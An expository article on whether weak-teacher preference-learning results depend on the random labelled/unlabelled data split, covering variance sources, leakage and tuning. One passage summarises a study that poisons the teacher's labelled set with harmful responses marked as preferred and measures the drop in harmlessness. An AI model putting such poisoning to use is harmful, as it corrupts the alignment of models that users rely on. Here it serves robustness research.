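# Checking that preference-learning results do not depend on the data split

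## What a labelled and unlabelled split is, and why a result can depend on it

Preference learning trains language models on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training on many of these judgements makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people chose. Developers use it after a model's general training, mostly to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Collecting the judgements, or labels, is slow and expensive, while a language model can generate any number of responses for very little money, so many researchers try to use few human labels.

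A common experiment starts with a dataset in which people have labelled every pair. Researchers split it at random, keep the labels on one part and set aside the labels on the other. One model learns from the labelled part and labels the rest, and a second model learns from those machine-made labels. If the second model is as good as one that learned from the human labels, the researchers conclude that machine labels can replace human ones. They base this conclusion on one split, and a different split would have given the first model different examples to learn from, which might have changed the conclusion.

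### Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Without its label, the pair is a prompt and two responses in no particular order.

Most methods assume that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that these scores determine how often people pick one response over another. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual form of that assumption:

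$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The more one response's reward exceeds the other's, the more likely a person is to choose it. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded human choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the labelled pairs.

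Earlier practice was to fit such a reward model first and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pairs directly. Their loss, DPO for short, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

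Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before preference training. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected response does.

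The term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and Rafailov and colleagues treat it as an implicit reward. A model trained with DPO can therefore score two new responses, and the one with the higher implicit reward gets the label "chosen".

### From one pool to two students

Call the whole set of pairs the pool. The experiment then has five steps.

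1. Divide the pool at random into a labelled and an unlabelled set. One particular assignment of pairs to the two sets is a split. The labelled share of the pool is the split ratio, whichever pairs make it up.
2. Train the teacher, usually a small model, on the labelled set.
3. Run the teacher over the unlabelled set. It scores both responses of each pair, and the higher score wins. The outcome is a pseudo-label, a preference label from a model instead of a person.
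4. Align the student, usually a larger model, on the unlabelled set with the pseudo-labels.
5. Train a second student of the same size on the same unlabelled pairs, this time with the labels people gave them, and compare the two on test prompts.

The experiment compares two conditions, called arms, which are teacher labels and human labels. Because step 5 reuses the unlabelled set, the arms should differ only in where the labels came from. Before DPO, the student usually learns to imitate the chosen responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a different label changes the student's starting point as well as its preference training.

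A run is one pass through the whole pipeline, from the split to the evaluated student. Its split seed determines which pairs keep their labels. Its training seed determines initialisation, the order of the data and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Repeating the experiment with five training seeds but only one split seed trains five teachers on the same labelled pairs, so it does not measure how the result would change if other pairs were labelled.

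A new split seed moves many examples between the labelled and unlabelled sets, even when the ratio stays the same. If 30% of a pool is drawn at random twice, on average only 30% of the first labelled set also appears in the second. The teacher then trains mostly on different examples, so its pseudo-labels may change. Both students also train on a partly different unlabelled set, so the human-label arm's results can change too, even though it doesn't use a teacher.

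### How the students get their scores

A separate, fixed reward model grades the students' responses, because having people grade them would bring back the cost that the experiment is trying to avoid. The score it gives a response is called the gold reward, and papers usually report the average over the test prompts. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores from different reward models are not comparable.

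Gold reward accuracy (GRA) is the share of prompts on which the aligned student's response gets a higher gold reward than the response of the model before preference training. It doesn't measure how much higher the reward is. Among the sample answers in Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, preference training raised the gold reward by 26.5 points on a question about a baby's teeth and by 1.6 on one about leftover coffee grounds, and each would count as one win. GRA also depends on the starting model because, as Afzali and colleagues point out, a stronger one leaves less room to improve. Each arm in their paper starts from SFT on its own labels, so if GRA compares each arm with its own starting model, two arms can have the same GRA but produce responses of different quality.

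The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, often GPT-4, prefers one model's response to another's. Its meaning depends on which models are compared. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) had GPT-4 compare the student trained on teacher labels with the student trained on human labels on 100 random prompts, so 50% means the two students tied. Afzali and colleagues report win rates against the SFT baseline, where 50% would mean that preference training brought no improvement.

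### The running case

Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset in which crowd workers judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. After they removed long examples, about 100,000 training pairs remained. Their teacher was OPT-125M, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on the chosen responses in the labelled set, applied DPO, and used its implicit reward to label the remaining pairs.

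With half the pool labelled, an OPT-1.3B student reached an average gold reward of 4.84 when trained on the teacher's labels and 4.63 when trained on the human ones. Tao and Li concluded that feedback from a weak model can match or exceed human feedback. Their claim is about the students' performance rather than the labels themselves, since the teacher agreed with the human annotators on only 60.6% of the pairs. The claim also rests on a gap of 0.21 points, which is small compared with the roughly 2.4 to 2.6 points that the student gained in each case from its score of about 2.2 before fine-tuning.

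Afzali and colleagues built on this design and changed the teacher. They replaced its output layer with one that gives a single score $s(x,y)$, fitted that score with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then weighted each pair in the student's loss by the teacher's confidence:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)) - 0.5\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response the teacher scored higher. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0 and drops out. A lead of 1 gives a weight of about 0.46, a lead of 3 about 0.9. They call the method CW-DPO, and compare it with plain DPO on human labels and with an unweighted version after Tao and Li. Their default is a random split with 30% of the pool labelled. The pool comes from HH-RLHF again, though after their own filtering it holds 70,781 training pairs.

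In their most quotable result, CW-DPO with 20% of the annotations reached a GRA of 70.3%, beating the 69.7% that ordinary DPO reached with all the human annotations. This comparison differs from the one in step 5 because the all-human student trains on the whole pool, while the CW-DPO student trains only on the unlabelled 80%. A new split would therefore change the CW-DPO student's data and its teacher, but not the all-human student's data.

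The margin of 0.6 points is small. The filtered HH-RLHF test set has 3,805 prompts, so even if Afzali and colleagues used all of them, the two students are only about 23 prompts apart. Elsewhere in the paper, DPO on all the HH-RLHF human labels scores 71.9% with an OPT-1.3B student and 72.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger student from another model family, and both figures are above 70.3%. They may come from a somewhat different set-up, but the gap between 69.7% and 71.9% is more than three times the margin behind the claim. The paper's broader results support CW-DPO more strongly. With 30% of the annotations, it beat the all-human student in seven of eight comparisons across datasets and students. The exception was the full HH-RLHF set with OPT-1.3B, where it lost 69.9% to 71.9%.

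*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also uses this design. Its labelled part is 611 pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference scores come from GPT-4. Its unlabelled part is 20,786 single responses from a different dataset. One model serves as both teacher and student, and it counts a response as good or bad according to whether its reward passes a threshold. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7%, against 19.1% for the best rival method with ten times as many labels. A new split would redraw only the 611 pairs, but those are all the preference labels the model gets.

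### Would another draw give the same conclusion?

Afzali and colleagues say they report results from a single run because of the computational cost, "consistent with Tao & Li (2025)". Tao and Li's main figures do come from single runs, but in an appendix they redrew the split five times for the OPT-1.3B student, and the teacher's labels again came out ahead on average. The results for their larger students, and the comparison of 70.3% with 69.7%, have only one number per arm.

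With one number per arm, we can't tell how much of a gap comes from the method and how much from the draw. Suppose the true difference between the arms is zero, and redrawing the split typically moves the measured difference by half a point of gold reward in either direction. A single run would then often show a gap as large as 0.21, and would favour the teacher's labels about half the time. If redrawing typically moves the difference by only 0.02, a gap of 0.21 is too large for the draw to explain. The question for any such experiment is therefore whether another random draw of the labelled examples, from the same pool and at the same ratio, would lead to the same conclusion.

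Repeating an experiment on another dataset tests whether the finding holds more widely, but not how much it depends on the split. Tao and Li repeated theirs on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, and the OPT-1.3B student scored 3.29 with the teacher's labels and 2.71 with human labels. This is good evidence that the finding extends beyond dialogue. It also makes pure luck a less likely explanation, since the same accident would have to happen twice. But a new dataset changes the task, the annotators and the pool all at once. If the results had disagreed, the split would have been one of several possible causes, and their agreement doesn't show how much the HH-RLHF gap would change if that dataset were split again.

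Another check is to change the judge. Tao and Li scored their HH-RLHF students with two other reward models. Each cell lists the teacher-label student first and the human-label student second.

| Student | Main judge | DeBERTa-based judge | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 / 4.63 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 9.63 / 8.67 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 / 5.39 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 10.38 / 9.68 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 / 6.19 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 11.01 / 10.42 |
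| OPT-13B | 6.91 / 6.69 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 11.24 / 10.65 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the teacher's labels. The exception, by a very small margin, is the OPT-1.3B student under the DeBERTa-based judge. This reasonably addresses the concern that one reward model happens to favour one student's style, but not the concern about the random split, because a new judge only rescores existing students. Tao and Li made their main split with random seed 22. If that seed happened to give the teacher an unusually good set of examples, the advantage would appear in all three columns.

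## How a change of split reaches the aligned model

Redrawing the split changes the labelled pairs used to train the teacher and the unlabelled pairs used to train both students. The new teacher flips some of the pseudo-labels, and its confidence in the others rises or falls. The students then learn from these changed labels and confidences. The effect on the final score depends on how many labels flip, which ones flip, and how sensitive the score is to them.

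### From labelled pairs to pseudo-labels

Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M teachers on different shares of HH-RLHF and compared the teachers' labels with the human ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the two labels agreed.

| Data | 10% labelled | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Helpful | 61.9 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 65.3 |
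| Both | 56.7 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.2 |

Once the teacher is trained on 30% of the data, adding thousands of labelled pairs hardly changes its accuracy, so swapping some pairs for others of the same kind probably wouldn't change it much either. But accuracy also seems to vary randomly by a point or two. It drops in all three rows when the share of data rises from 40% to 50%, and more data should not normally make a teacher worse. In another experiment in the same paper, teachers of the same type, apparently also trained on 30% of the data, reached 69.1% on harmless, 64.2% on helpful and 63.8% on both. These figures differ from the table by 1.1 to 1.9 points, some higher and some lower, and the paper doesn't explain why.

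Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many labels would flip. Two teachers that each agree with people on 62% of pairs could disagree with each other on anywhere from none of the pairs to 76% of them, the latter if they never made the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on $2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38 = 47\%$ of pairs. Teachers trained on overlapping draws from one pool presumably share many mistakes, so the real figure should be lower, but measuring it requires both teachers to label the same pairs.

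Older evidence comes from reward models that differ only in their seeds. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On summarisation and helpfulness data, the models' accuracies on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 newly generated responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common. A teacher's task is also easier, because it chooses between two responses from the dataset it trained on. A new teacher normally starts from the same pretrained model as the old one, which made reward models agree more in these experiments.

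Score gaps show which labels are likely to flip. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and ran them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. On a scale of 1 to 20, the median variance of the accepted response's score ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 across prompt types. Some of this variance may come from shifts in a model's whole scale, which don't affect its labels. The variance of the gap between the accepted and rejected responses was smaller, averaging 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

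We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often labels flip. If a pair's gap is roughly normally distributed across retrained models, with mean $g$ and standard deviation $s$, a single model reverses the label with probability $\Phi(-g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For chat prompts $s$ is about 1.5, so about 26% of models would reverse the label of a pair with an average gap of 1, but only about 3% would if the average gap were 3. For reasoning prompts $s$ is about 0.3, and almost no model would reverse the label of a pair with an average gap of 1. Flips should therefore mostly affect pairs for which the teacher's gap is small.

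All of these reward models learned from the same data, so the disagreement comes from training alone. Retraining only the scoring layer is enough to produce it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen language model, and the scores for the same response still had an average variance above 4. New labelled pairs would be another source of disagreement.

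### From pseudo-labels to the student

Tao and Li tested how much the student depends on the labels. They trained one OPT-1.3B student only on the pairs where the teacher agreed with people and another only on the pairs where it disagreed. For comparison, they also flipped a random 39.4% of the human labels, which matches the teacher's rate of disagreement. Before fine-tuning, the student scored about 2.2.

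| What the student trained on | Labels matching people | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, teacher's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only pairs where the teacher agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only pairs where the teacher disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| All pairs, human labels with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the randomly chosen pairs with correct human labels | 100% | 4.57 |
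| Only the randomly flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

A student whose every label contradicted the human annotators still scored 4.01, while the student with randomly flipped labels scored 1.53, below the untrained model. The scores differed because of which labels were wrong. Where the teacher and the annotators disagreed, the gold reward model scored the teacher's choice higher on 44.3% of pairs, and the teacher's choices averaged 5.17 against 5.53 for the annotators' choices. Across the full human-labelled data, the chosen and rejected responses averaged 5.77 and 4.23. The teacher's wrong labels therefore lowered the gold reward of the chosen response by about 0.4 points per pair on average, compared with about 1.5 for random flips.

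If redrawing the split mostly flips the labels of close pairs, as the score gaps suggest, the student's gold reward may hardly change even when thousands of labels do.

However, the same insensitivity makes a comparison between the arms less informative. The teacher-label and human-label students have identical labels on 60.6% of their pairs. On the rest, the two responses often have similar gold rewards, so the students could tie even if the teacher judged those pairs poorly. A tie would therefore show only that the teacher's labels are good enough for this metric, not that they are as good as human labels.

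The metric's insensitivity also makes the claimed gap of 0.21 harder to interpret. Going from labels that always match people to labels that never do lowered the score by only 0.77, and part of that drop came from the second student having fewer pairs. On that scale 0.21 is quite large, but the table has another gap of the same size, between 4.78 and 4.57. Those two students trained on the same number of pairs, all with human-approved labels, and differed only in which pairs they got. The student that scored 4.78 got the pairs on which the teacher agreed with people, not a random selection, so an ordinary redraw should usually have a smaller effect. Still, the choice of pairs can apparently produce a gap as large as the claimed one. The gap between the arms therefore needs to be compared with how much the score moves after a redraw, since an insensitive metric can shrink both.

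Changing the teacher model also changes the student's score. The OPT-1.3B student scored 4.55 with GPT-Neo-125M as the teacher, 4.84 with OPT-125M and 4.87 with Pythia-160M. Of these three small teachers, only GPT-Neo-125M did worse than human labels, which gave 4.63. The student's score varied by 0.32 across the teachers, though a different pretrained model is a bigger change than a different split.

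Afzali and colleagues deliberately varied the labelled set by training Qwen2.5-0.5B teachers on different mixtures of harmless and helpful pairs. Each teacher then labelled the same balanced unlabelled set for a Qwen2.5-7B student, so any effect had to come through the teacher.

| Labelled mixture | Harmless, CW-DPO | Harmless, unweighted | Helpful, CW-DPO | Helpful, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
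| 50% harmless, 50% helpful | 60.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| 80% harmless, 20% helpful | 61.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| 20% harmless, 80% helpful | 56.1 | 52.2 | 67.1 | 62.4 |

The student's GRA moved by as much as 4.9 points, but a random draw would never produce a mixture with 80% harmless pairs. About half of the 70,781 pairs in the pool are harmless, and in a random 30% sample that share has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, so 80% is about 100 standard deviations away. If GRA changed in proportion to the mixture, a typical random draw would move it by about 0.05 points.

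The draw matters more when there are few labelled pairs. The UltraFeedback experiment by Lee and colleagues used 611. In a random sample of that size, the share of pairs with a trait that half the pool has would vary by about 2 percentage points. At the same rate, that would change GRA by about 0.3 points. This estimate covers only one trait, and a random draw changes many others at once. The three labelled sets in the table also don't overlap, so part of each shift may come from an ordinary redraw and a new training run.

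### The unlabelled pairs change as well

Tao and Li varied the labelled share of the pool, which also changes the unlabelled set that both students train on.

| Labelled share | Teacher labels | Human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4.31 | 4.37 | −0.06 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 4.74 | −0.02 |
| 1/4 | 4.78 | 4.69 | +0.09 |
| 1/2 | 4.84 | 4.63 | +0.21 |

The human-label student scored lower with about 94,000 training pairs (first row) than with 50,000 (last row). The amount of data is unlikely to explain this, so the particular pairs or the training run may be responsible. From the first row to the second, both students gained about 0.4 points and the difference between them changed by only 0.04, as would happen if the same cause affected both.

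### Confidence weights, thresholds and repeated rounds

Without weighting, a flip in the teacher's preference has the same effect however close the two replies' scores were. If the teacher's score gap for a pair moves from 0.2 to −0.2, the student goes from being trained at full weight to prefer one reply to being trained at full weight to prefer the other. CW-DPO's confidence weight is about 0.1 for a gap of that size, so the same flip has only about a tenth of the effect. Some flips are harmless even without weights. One pair in Afzali and colleagues' examples consists of the reply "You're welcome." twice, so it doesn't matter which copy the teacher prefers.

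But weighting also concentrates the training on fewer pairs. If half the pairs have a weight of 0.9 and half a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 61% of the number of pairs, by the usual formula $(\sum C)^2 / \sum C^2$. The result then depends more on which pairs have the high weights. A mistake the teacher makes with high confidence also keeps nearly its full weight. In one example, the teacher contradicted the human label with a confidence of 0.9999, on a question about avoiding taxes where neither response made much sense.

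The mixture experiment does not clearly support Afzali and colleagues' conclusion that the unweighted method has "substantially higher sensitivity" to the labelled set. Across the four comparisons with the balanced mixture, the average shift was 3.0 points for CW-DPO and 3.7 for the unweighted method, from single runs. Their poisoning experiment is stronger evidence. They added harmful responses marked as preferred to the labelled set, and raising the share of these responses from 5% to 20% lowered GRA on harmless prompts from 69.3% to 65.1% for CW-DPO and from 70.1% to 62.2% for the unweighted method. In both experiments the methods also trained their teachers differently, so the weights may not explain all of the difference in sensitivity.

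A threshold is more abrupt than a weight, because each pair is either kept or dropped. Keeping the most confident 30% of the unlabelled HH-RLHF pairs leaves the student with about 15,000, and a new teacher will select a somewhat different 15,000. On the helpful data, an OPT-1.3B student reached a GRA of 70.1% with the top 30%, 66.3% with the top 40% and 68.0% with the top 50%. There is no obvious reason for 40% to do worse than both 30% and 50%, so some of this variation is probably chance.

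Thresholds are even riskier when the teacher judges single responses instead of pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Suppose a model correctly orders two pairs, scoring one 101 and 100 and the other 1 and 0. A threshold of 50 would accept both responses in the first pair and reject both in the second. The level can also vary between teachers.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PerSPL*, using reward models that predict individual users' preferences. They trained a model on labelled pairs, used it to label single responses that passed a confidence threshold, retrained from scratch with these responses added, and repeated the process. For users whose preferences were in the training data, the added labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without a correction for the score levels, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with a penalty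 that pulled the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

Repeated training could enlarge a split effect, because one round's mistakes become the next round's training data. In Xu and colleagues' results, uncorrected pseudo-labels raised the standard deviation across five seeds from 0.3 to 1.2 points in one setting and from 1.3 to 2.1 in another, but lowered it slightly in two others. With the correction, the standard deviation was at most 0.1 points higher than with labelled data alone, and usually lower. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but repeated training doesn't seem to make results less stable as long as the scores are comparable across prompts.

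When the teacher labels the student's own responses during training, those responses drift away from the teacher's training data. Afzali and colleagues tried this with a Qwen2.5-3B student, and CW-DPO's GRA on HH-RLHF fell from 61.3% to 55.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a model's responses as reinforcement learning went on. The choice of split might therefore matter more with this kind of labelling, though neither paper tested that.

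### The result as a sum of parts

Let $Y_a$ be the score of arm $a$ in one run. It depends on the split $s$, the teacher's training seed $t$, the student's training seed $u$, the sample of test prompts $q$, and the randomness $d$ in generating and judging the responses. The score can then be written as

$$Y_a = \mu_a + S_a(s) + T_a(s,t) + U_a(s,t,u) + Q_a(s,t,u,q) + D_a(s,t,u,q,d)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the arm's average over everything. Each later term is the change in the expected score from learning one more thing about the run. For example,

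$$S_a(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid s] - \mu_a, \qquad T_a(s,t) = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid s,t] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid s]$$

Each term averages zero once the earlier ones are known, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(Y_a) = \sigma^2_{S,a} + \sigma^2_{T,a} + \sigma^2_{U,a} + \sigma^2_{Q,a} + \sigma^2_{D,a}$$

The first of these, the split variance $\sigma^2_{S,a}$, measures how much the arm's average score would vary between splits if researchers could repeat everything else indefinitely on each split.

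The teacher seed is nested in the split. Teachers trained with seed 7 on two different splits have different training data, so seed 7 has no general effect. The student seed is nested in the teacher, or directly in the split for the human-label arm, which has no $T$ term. The randomness in generating a response is nested in the student and the prompt. The test prompts are not nested in these, because every student normally answers the same ones. An unusually easy test set therefore raises the scores in every run, and repeating the runs will not reveal it.

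Students are nested within teachers, and teachers within splits, so the variance that a repeat can detect depends on the level repeated. Retraining the student with new seeds under one teacher measures the student variance $\sigma^2_U$ but not the variance from the split. Redrawing the split and using new seeds each time measures the split, teacher and student variances combined. Separating them requires repeats at more than one level.

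The comparison between arms depends on the paired difference, in which both students share the split, the test prompts and, where possible, the student seed. Its split variance is

$$\text{Var}(S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{human}}) = \sigma^2_{S,\text{teacher}} + \sigma^2_{S,\text{human}} - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_{\text{teacher}}, S_{\text{human}})$$

The more the two arms move together, the larger the covariance and the less variance is left.

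| Source of variation | Arms affected | In the paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Split, through the unlabelled pairs | Both | Largely cancels |
| Split, through the teacher | Teacher labels only | Stays |
| Teacher seed | Teacher labels only | Stays |
| Student seed | Both | May partly cancel if shared |
| Test prompts | Both | Shared difficulty cancels |
| Generating and judging responses | Both | Adds up if independent |

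Even when the students share a seed, its effect doesn't cancel completely, because they see the data in the same order but learn from different labels. Tao and Li give a rough indication of how much pairing the test prompts helps. They measured how similar each student's responses were to the ones people had chosen, and the two students' similarity scores had an $R^2$ of 0.58 across prompts, a correlation of about 0.76. If gold rewards were equally correlated, pairing would remove about three quarters of the test-sampling variance of the difference.

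Pairing helps less in Afzali and colleagues' comparison of 70.3% with 69.7%. The split affects the CW-DPO student's score but not the all-human student's, so subtracting one score from the other does not cancel the split's effect.

### How large the parts are

The broadest measurement comes from ordinary supervised learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) examined five tasks, including image classification and two text tasks with the language model BERT. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. They also repeated the search for training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times per search method, and this added about as much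 variance as initialisation on average.

These results support redrawing the data instead of changing only the training seed, but they don't give the size of the split variance in a preference experiment. Each redraw also changed the test examples, and a simple model of chance in the test set explained most of the variation. In the running case the test set stays fixed, so that variation would count as test-sampling noise. The classifiers also learned directly from the data, with no teacher in between. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that their separate variances don't add up to the total, because they measured each one with every other source held at one particular value. The decomposition above avoids this problem by averaging over the other sources.

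Readers can also easily mistake what a published seed covers. Xu and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds for every method, including an existing reward model used without further training. Its accuracy still varied by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Training randomness can't explain this variation, so the seeds probably changed the data as well.

A language-model judge adds its own noise. For each pair of responses, Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which was better. On average, 84% of its answers matched its majority choice on pairs where the teacher and the annotators agreed, but this fell to 66% where they disagreed, not far above the minimum of 50%.

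Tao and Li's five redraws provide the most direct evidence for the whole pipeline. They report variances of 0.12 for the teacher-label arm and 0.14 for the human-label arm, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37 points of gold reward. Both standard deviations are larger than the original gap of 0.21. But these figures describe each arm separately, and the paired difference may vary much less. They also include the effects of anything else that changed between runs, and Tao and Li don't say whether the training seeds stayed fixed.

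Differences in setup can change scores by more than any of this. In Afzali and colleagues' main comparison, the Qwen2.5-7B student with human HH-RLHF labels has a GRA of 71.1%. In their threshold experiment, what looks like the same student scores 61.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The test set is too large for sampling noise to account for 9.3 points, and a change of teacher cannot be the cause because this arm has no teacher. An unreported change in the data or training is more likely, so scores from different experiments in the paper are not safe to compare.

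## Drawing the splits

A fixed procedure for drawing splits helps prevent unexplained differences like this one. Every run starts from the same pool and the same test set, and only the choice of labelled pairs changes. Several steps also guard against leakage, where the teacher's training data contain information about the particular pairs it will later label. Leakage helps only the teacher-label arm, because the human-label arm has no teacher. It helps on every split, so repeating the experiment doesn't reveal it.

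### Preparing the pool

Filtering the data once, before any split, and using the result for every arm gives all arms the same pool. Tao and Li set a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for HH-RLHF, as did Afzali and colleagues, but Tao and Li's pool was about 29,000 pairs larger. Models divide text into tokens differently, so filtering with each model's own tokeniser can produce a different pool for each model. The input format can also change the pool. When Afzali and colleagues tried a teacher that takes both responses together as input, the longer inputs pushed more pairs over the limit, so that teacher had less data than the one it was compared with.

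The next step is to remove duplicates, meaning pairs with the same prompt and the same two responses in either order. If 30% of the pool is labelled, a random split puts the two copies of a duplicated pair on opposite sides $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. The teacher then labels a pair it was already trained on. One way to check for this is to compare how often the teacher agrees with people on unlabelled pairs that have a copy in the labelled set and on those that don't. Pairs with two identical responses, like the "You're welcome." example, should be removed too, because they contain no preference.

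Different pairs can also share a prompt. In TL;DR, people compared several summaries of the same Reddit post, so a teacher could learn from one pair that a summary is poor and apply that to another. In HH-RLHF, the prompt can be a whole conversation. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks what equipment snorkelling requires, gets an answer, and then asks about life jackets. A pair about the opening question would belong to the same conversation.

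Pairs that share a prompt should all go on the same side of the split. Suppose a prompt has four pairs and each has a 30% chance of being labelled. If the pairs are split individually, an unlabelled pair has a $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ chance that at least one of the other three is labelled. Training one teacher on a split by pair and another on a split by prompt shows whether this matters. If the second agrees with people noticeably less often, the first was probably relying on shared prompts. Splitting by pair is right only if the real project would label some responses to a prompt by hand and leave the others to the teacher.

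Afzali and colleagues describe a length filter and a random split, but no deduplication or grouping, so some of their teachers' accuracy may come from leakage.

### Test and tuning sets

The test set should share no groups with the training data and should contain the same prompts in every run. If the dataset comes with its own test set, any group that also appears there should be removed from the training data. Otherwise, student models may score well on prompts they trained on, and this will show in their lower scores on test prompts with no match in the training data. For their combined HH-RLHF experiments, Afzali and colleagues sampled test prompts at random from the harmless and helpful test sets. Such a sample needs its own fixed seed, because the same student model would score differently on different prompts.

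The next step is to reserve a tuning set for choosing the learning rate, $\beta$ and any confidence threshold. Researchers who choose these settings by test score are choosing partly on chance, so their method's lead tends to shrink on new prompts.

The teacher-label and human-label arms need the same amount of tuning. Tao and Li tried five values of $\beta$ with the OPT-1.3B student, and both arms scored highest at 0.1, where the teacher-label student led by 4.84 to 4.63. At 0.05 the teacher-label student scored almost the same, 4.81, but the human-label student fell to 4.50. A researcher who tuned only the teacher-label arm could easily have chosen 0.05 and reported a lead of 0.31 instead of 0.21.

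The same problem arose earlier in semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) re-implemented several methods for classifying images. They gave each method 1,000 tuning trials, and did the same for a baseline that used only the labelled images. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the re-implementation, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, an improvement of about 4 points instead of 22. The re-implementation also used a different network, but much of the original improvement apparently came from a weak baseline.

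Human labels in the tuning set should count towards the labelling budget. Oliver and colleagues point out that many papers on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, trained on 1,000 labelled images but tuned on about 7,000. A real project with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. In a preference experiment, tuning the student requires no human labels, because the gold reward model can score its responses to spare prompts. Tuning the teacher does require them if researchers choose its settings by how often it agrees with people.

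A small tuning set can't reliably show which of several similar settings is best. Oliver and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 examples. Their formula covers the worst case. The usual normal approximation gives about 9,000 for a teacher that agrees with people on about 62% of pairs, and 1,000 pairs would measure that teacher's accuracy only to within three points. Comparing two models on the same examples can reduce the noise, but when Oliver and colleagues did this with validation sets a tenth the size of the training set, they still couldn't distinguish between the methods they were comparing.

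Researchers should choose the settings on a practice split that won't count towards the results, then keep them fixed. Otherwise, differences in results between splits will also reflect differences in tuning.

### Drawing and recording the labelled set

Shuffle the groups with the split seed and take them in order until they contain the intended share of pairs. Drawing individual pairs at this stage would undo the grouping.

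The split also needs its own random number generator. If one global seed controls both the split and the training, researchers who change it to measure training noise will also change the labelled pairs. They can catch this mistake by comparing the lists of labelled pairs from two runs that should have used the same split.

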